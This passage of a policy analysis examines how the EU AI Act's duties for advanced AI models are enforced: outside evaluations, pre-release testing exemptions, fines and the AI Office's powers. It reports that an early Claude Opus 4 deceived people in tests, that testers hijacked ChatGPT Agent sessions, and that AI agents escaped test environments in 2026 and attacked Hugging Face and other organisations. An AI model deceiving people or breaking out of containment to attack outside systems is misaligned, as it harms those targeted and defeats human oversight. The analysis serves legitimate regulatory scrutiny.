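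SecureBio's advice appeared after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. The easier version may have been unable to measure any further improvement. But someone who read only the o3 report would have missed the difference, and OpenAI may have missed it too.

In another case, the developer and an outside evaluator agreed. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour, and the company said it had largely fixed the cause before release.

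In September 2025, OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two security flaws it had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI, the testers could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These cases show that outside testers can add something even at companies with large safety teams. They don't show how often this happens, because any serious disagreement that a company kept confidential would not be counted.

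### What auditors found in other industries

A medical device fraud shows the limits of outside assessment. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed its quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), it never inspected the implants or the company's business records. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices.

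The yearly audits of very large online platforms are more encouraging. In the first round, published mostly in late 2024, auditors gave several platforms a negative overall opinion even though the platforms were paying them. A single failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, so these results do not mean that the platforms ignored the law. Auditors can also check whether a platform keeps a public archive of its advertisements much more easily than they can judge whether it has done enough about a risk to democracy. AI auditors would likewise find it easier to check that a test took place than to judge whether it was good enough.

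### Early gaps or a conflict of interest?

Defenders of self-assessment point out that safety frameworks barely existed before 2023. Twelve companies had published one by 2025, and several have since expanded theirs. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its work matches the code. Reed and colleagues also have the impression that model reports have become more detailed.

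Developers know their models best, and their staff can test unfinished versions every day. The rules are not yet settled. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk focuses on how companies should divide roles, because that part of the commitment most needs clarification. It would be unfair to expect every company to have divided these roles correctly a year earlier.

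Critics reply that almost all the evidence of progress comes from documents the companies chose to publish, and they doubt that the companies' promises will last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If companies each promise to keep a safeguard only while all the others keep theirs, any one of them can release the rest from their promises by dropping its own.

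The defenders have the better case on test methods, which even experts are still working out, but the critics are more convincing about governance and disclosure. A company can arrange an internal audit or list its changes without any scientific advance, so when it doesn't, the reason has more to do with its priorities than with how new the field is.

Neither side has much reason to dispute that the leading companies publish far more than the rest, that few outsiders can repeat their risk tests, or that companies have loosened some important promises. Both could also accept the summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the means of developing AI responsibly are growing, but unevenly and more slowly than the use of AI.

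### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from comparing developers' risk assessments with independent ones of the same models. The AI Office could choose models at random, ask qualified outsiders to repeat the main assessments without seeing the developers' conclusions, and count how often the outsiders put a model in a higher risk tier than its developer had.

Even 40 such tests would help. If outsiders found a higher tier than the developer had in two of them, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 17% (the 95% confidence interval), and self-assessment would look fairly reliable. If they did so in 12 of them, the range would be 17% to 47%, and relying on developers would be hard to defend. The direction of the errors also matters, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. If developers' errors nearly always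 made their models look safer, that would point to a bias.

The AI Office could start with documents it already receives. It could compare signatories' model reports with those of their external evaluators, and use Zhu's method to count unannounced changes between versions of a framework. It could also use serious incident reports to measure how often harm came from a risk the developer had judged acceptable. The Office could publish the totals without naming companies or revealing how anyone's safeguards work.

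## Do the duties cover models before release, and can they be enforced?

If the law applied only after release, independent checks of developers' risk assessments would miss some dangers, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The AI Act's duties probably apply when a company tests a new version of a model it already sells, but the Act's wording favours the view that they don't cover a model that has never left the laboratory. The European Commission has strong powers over released models but has only begun to use them, and some member states had no authority to enforce the Act's bans when those bans took effect.

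### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations. In both cases, the AI agents had escaped a test environment.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It had sent its first requests to developers on 24 August, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the break-ins to October.

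On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

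The Commission then asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Its sources indicated that the case might be that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers. Those answers do not seem to be public, and neither company immediately commented to Bloomberg. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

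### The case that testing is exempt

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies rely on two exemptions. One, Article 2(6), excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (gdpr.blog.hu, *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7*, 2024). It covers a university's experimental model but is a poor fit for a model that a company is preparing to sell.

Article 2(8) is more useful to companies. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model is placed on the market. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that this includes research aimed at making a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's answers in *Scope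 and objectives* also describe such activities as exempt.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident onto Hugging Face's servers doesn't fit this definition well. The servers are outside a laboratory, but nobody planned to try out the agent there.

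Exempt research must still comply with other EU law. An EU directive makes hacking a crime only if it is intentional, so the directive would be hard to use against a developer that lost control of its agents. Data protection law could apply if the agents reached personal data.

### The case that the duties start earlier

The opposing argument begins with Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Recital 114 adds that providers should take appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle starts when the large pre-training run begins, months before anyone outside the company can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code of practice, which requires some risk assessment during development.

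LexisNexis notes that the Commission has acknowledged that some model duties relate to the development stage. These duties include notifying the Commission that a model will exceed the computation threshold, documenting its training and testing, and mitigating the sources of systemic risk.

The notification duty is a stronger example than the documentation duty. A provider can owe the notification before release, so the Act covers some of what happens earlier. But a provider might owe the documentation only on the day of release, even though it has to collect the information during training. The same could be true of the risk assessment. A developer would then have to be able to show at release that it had dealt with the dangers of development, but would break no duty if it never released the model.

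The purpose of the law supports the Commission's view that the duties apply before release. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the code must examine, and a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it. A duty that started only at release would come too late to prevent that.

Recital 97 offers support to both sides. It states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation", which seems to favour the Commission, but the next sentence excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The sentence before the quoted one makes an exception for models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. "Always" most naturally removes that exception and leaves the one for research in place. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*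 (2024) also reads the internal-use exception as unavailable for models with systemic risk.

Courts also expect a clear legal basis for a fine, so a judge who found the two sentences equally persuasive would probably rule for the company.

### Why it matters which model escaped

The strength of each argument depends on the history of the model in the test.

| Model in the test | Do the systemic-risk duties apply during the test? | Main reason |
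|---|---|---|
| A new model that the company never releases | Probably not | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves it out |
| A new model that the company releases later | Probably not yet | The duties begin with release, but the risk assessment must then cover development |
| A new version of a model already on the market | Probably | The Commission treats both versions as one model |
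| An unreleased model that staff in the EU use for everyday work | Probably | Everyday use is no longer only research |

Suppose a company releases a model in March and gives a copy of it extra training in computer security. In July, the copy escapes during a test. Both versions come from the same pre-training run, so under the Commission's guidelines they are the same model, which has been on the market since March. The test therefore did not take place "prior to" the model's release, and the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover it.

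The company could reasonably reply that the guidelines are not binding and that nobody outside the company had ever used the July version. But this argument would have the odd result that a developer could add dangerous abilities to a released model and have no duty to consider them until it published the update.

Treating all versions as one model can also work against the Commission. If the original version was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply, and that extra time may cover the July version too.

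Whether the duties cover everyday internal use may depend on where it happens. If employees in Dublin use an unreleased agent to write the company's software, the company has put a system into service, and the model inside it counts as being on the market. But the Act's definition of putting into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so a developer that used the agent only in its San Francisco offices could argue that it had not put the system into service.

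Article 55 also requires a provider to protect its released models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. If an agent could get from a test environment to the servers that hold a released model's weights, the provider may have protected that model inadequately, even if the agent itself was exempt.

The timing of the incidents also complicates enforcement. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could fine model providers only from 2 August 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. EU law generally does not allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the offence. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case about faults that continued into August 2026, such as inadequate containment or an outdated risk assessment, than about the break-in itself.

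### From questions to a recall

The Commission's powers over models become more intrusive in stages. Before the Commission uses most of these powers, the AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make a request. A company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

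The AI Office's next step is to test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for a dialogue beforehand about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. This suggests that the Commission may ask about what happens before release, at least where that helps it judge a model on the market.

Article 92 does not expressly say that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as having this power. The article refers to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models still in research. The Commission could presumably test an unreleased version of a model already on the market, but a provider might challenge a request for access to an entirely new model.

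**Measures.** European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can then request:

- steps to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- limits on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall

Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during the dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter.

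The conditions on these measures could slow the Commission down. The first item covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to order a better risk assessment. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can require measures against a systemic risk. It can restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation if this is necessary and appropriate, but that is a drastic response to poor testing alone.

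None of these measures suits a model that exists only inside a company. For example, the Commission cannot withdraw a model from the market if the company never released it.

### How large can the fines be?

The European Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and on any commitments the provider has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

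Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the Act's separate ceilings on fines for AI systems. For large companies, the ceiling is the higher of a fixed amount and a share of worldwide turnover. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* points out that turnover here means that of the whole group. The last column shows the maximum fine for a group with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum fine |
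|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| False or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |
| Any breach by a model provider, including false information | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |

The fine for a false answer can therefore be three times as high if the answer concerns a model rather than a chatbot. This is sensible, since the AI Office relies heavily on what model providers tell it. But a higher fine deters lying only if the Office has some chance of discovering the lie.

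For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies. A company that makes a nudification app and has a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €280,000 for breaking the ban, which might be less than a month's revenue. An order to take the app off the market would hurt the company much more.

### What the AI Office now supervises alone

The powers described so far concern models, but in July 2026 legislators also made the AI Office the only supervisor of certain AI systems. Under the amended Article 75, these are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok meets both descriptions.

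The exceptions for systems built on a company's own model cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

The Office supervises the companies that make these systems but usually not the organisations that use them.

| Company | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Maker of a chatbot that runs on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
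| Social network, designated as very large, with a built-in image tool based on another company's model | AI Office |
| Maker of the CV assistant, which runs on a bought model | National authority |
| Maker of a nudification app built on someone else's open model | National authority |
| Employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants | National authority |

The European Union says this makes supervision more coherent, because the Office already supervises the underlying models. The arrangement also prevents 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot. But an authority with evidence against a chatbot has to persuade the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Grok's flood of sexualised images lasted days, so a victim would have to hope that the Office acted sooner, which it can do on its own initiative or after a complaint.

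Articles 75a to 75d give the Office stronger powers over AI systems than it has over models. It can request information informally or require it by a binding decision. It can order a company to explain its system, provide access to it and keep relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National police can help them if the company resists.

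If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check only that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not decide whether the investigation is necessary or ask to see the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

The Office can enter only premises in the EU, so an inspection is less threatening to a company whose engineers and servers are in California, though the Office can still demand records kept elsewhere. Articles 91 to 93 give it no similar right to inspect premises in a case about a model. The Office may use what it finds in a systems inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes presumably include enforcing the model duties, so an inspection concerning a chatbot might produce evidence about the model inside it.

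A company under investigation can offer binding commitments. Suppose the maker of a chatbot promises to block all edits that undress people and to correct any reported failure within six hours. The Office can accept the promise and close the case without finding a breach, or reject it with reasons if the promise would not ensure compliance. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change, or if the company breaks its promise or is found to have supplied false information. Such deals can protect users quickly, but they do not settle whether the original safeguards were legal, so other companies learn less from them.

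If the Office finds a breach, it can fine the company and order it to correct the breach. It can also add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys, which is about €2.7 million a day for the €20 billion group. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, naming the companies, but Articles 93 and 101 contain no such duty for cases about models.

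### What stays with national authorities

National authorities supervise every AI system that the AI Office does not. They are responsible for most smaller companies, few of which train a general-purpose model, and for nearly all organisations that use AI. They also supervise most dedicated nudification apps, because the makers typically build on models that others have released. Enforcing the December ban against these apps therefore depends largely on national authorities.

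Member states should have named their authorities by 2 August 2025. *The Brussels Times* reported that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked one when the ban began on 2 December 2026. The ban applied to companies in those countries too, but nobody there could yet enforce it under the AI Act. A woman in Vienna who found an app selling fake nudes of her could not ask an Austrian AI authority to have the app removed, though she could still go to the police, the data protection authority or the courts.

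The gap also affects other countries, though less directly. A German authority can act against an app on the German market even if its maker is in Zagreb, but obtaining documents or inspecting offices would be harder without a Croatian counterpart. Each state also has to adopt its own rules on penalties, so a state may have an authority that cannot impose fines.

Legislators cited delays by national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but they did not similarly delay the new bans. That choice was defensible because companies do not need an authority to tell them that an app for generating nude images of classmates is illegal, and most states were ready to enforce the ban.

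### Does the AI Office have the means to act?

The European Commission maintains that the AI Office had the structures and skills it needed before its powers began. The Office prefers to try dialogue first, which helps it learn how the leading developers work. A company's engineers may also explain a problem more openly in a meeting than its lawyers would in a letter. But the Office sent formal requests within about three weeks of receiving its powers, which suggests that it does not intend to rely on dialogue alone.

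In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement. They want the Commission to be ready to move from asking questions to running evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

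Their second demand is the more important one. If OpenAI or Anthropic tells the Commission that its test environments are now secure, officials need people who can judge whether that is true. Independent experts can help, but someone at the Office has to choose the questions and understand the answers. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, some of whom work on research and industrial policy. Since then, legislators have added the largest chatbots and the AI in very large platforms to the Office's responsibilities.

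The amended Act requires the Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee a specific number of staff or amount of money. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but not the cost of checking companies that turn out to have complied. Fines go to the general EU budget.

Political pressure is harder to measure. The leading developers are American, and the US government has objected strongly to European penalties on its technology companies. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed that law, from entering the country. The Commission imposed the fine knowing it would be unpopular in Washington, so pressure evidently does not always prevent enforcement.

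The situation may have eased somewhat since then. According to Uuk, the *Financial Times* reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI after Donald Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. A Commission that wants such an agreement might avoid confronting American companies, but it would struggle to ask other governments for strict rules if it ignored agents that had escaped from their tests.

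Delay may be a greater danger than reluctance to enforce the Act. The Commission fined X about two years after opening its case. If it opened investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 and they took as long, it would decide them in late 2028, when both companies will probably have replaced the models involved. Binding commitments on containment and reporting could take effect much sooner and would avoid a long court case over the research exemption, but companies would still not know which of their tests the Act covers.
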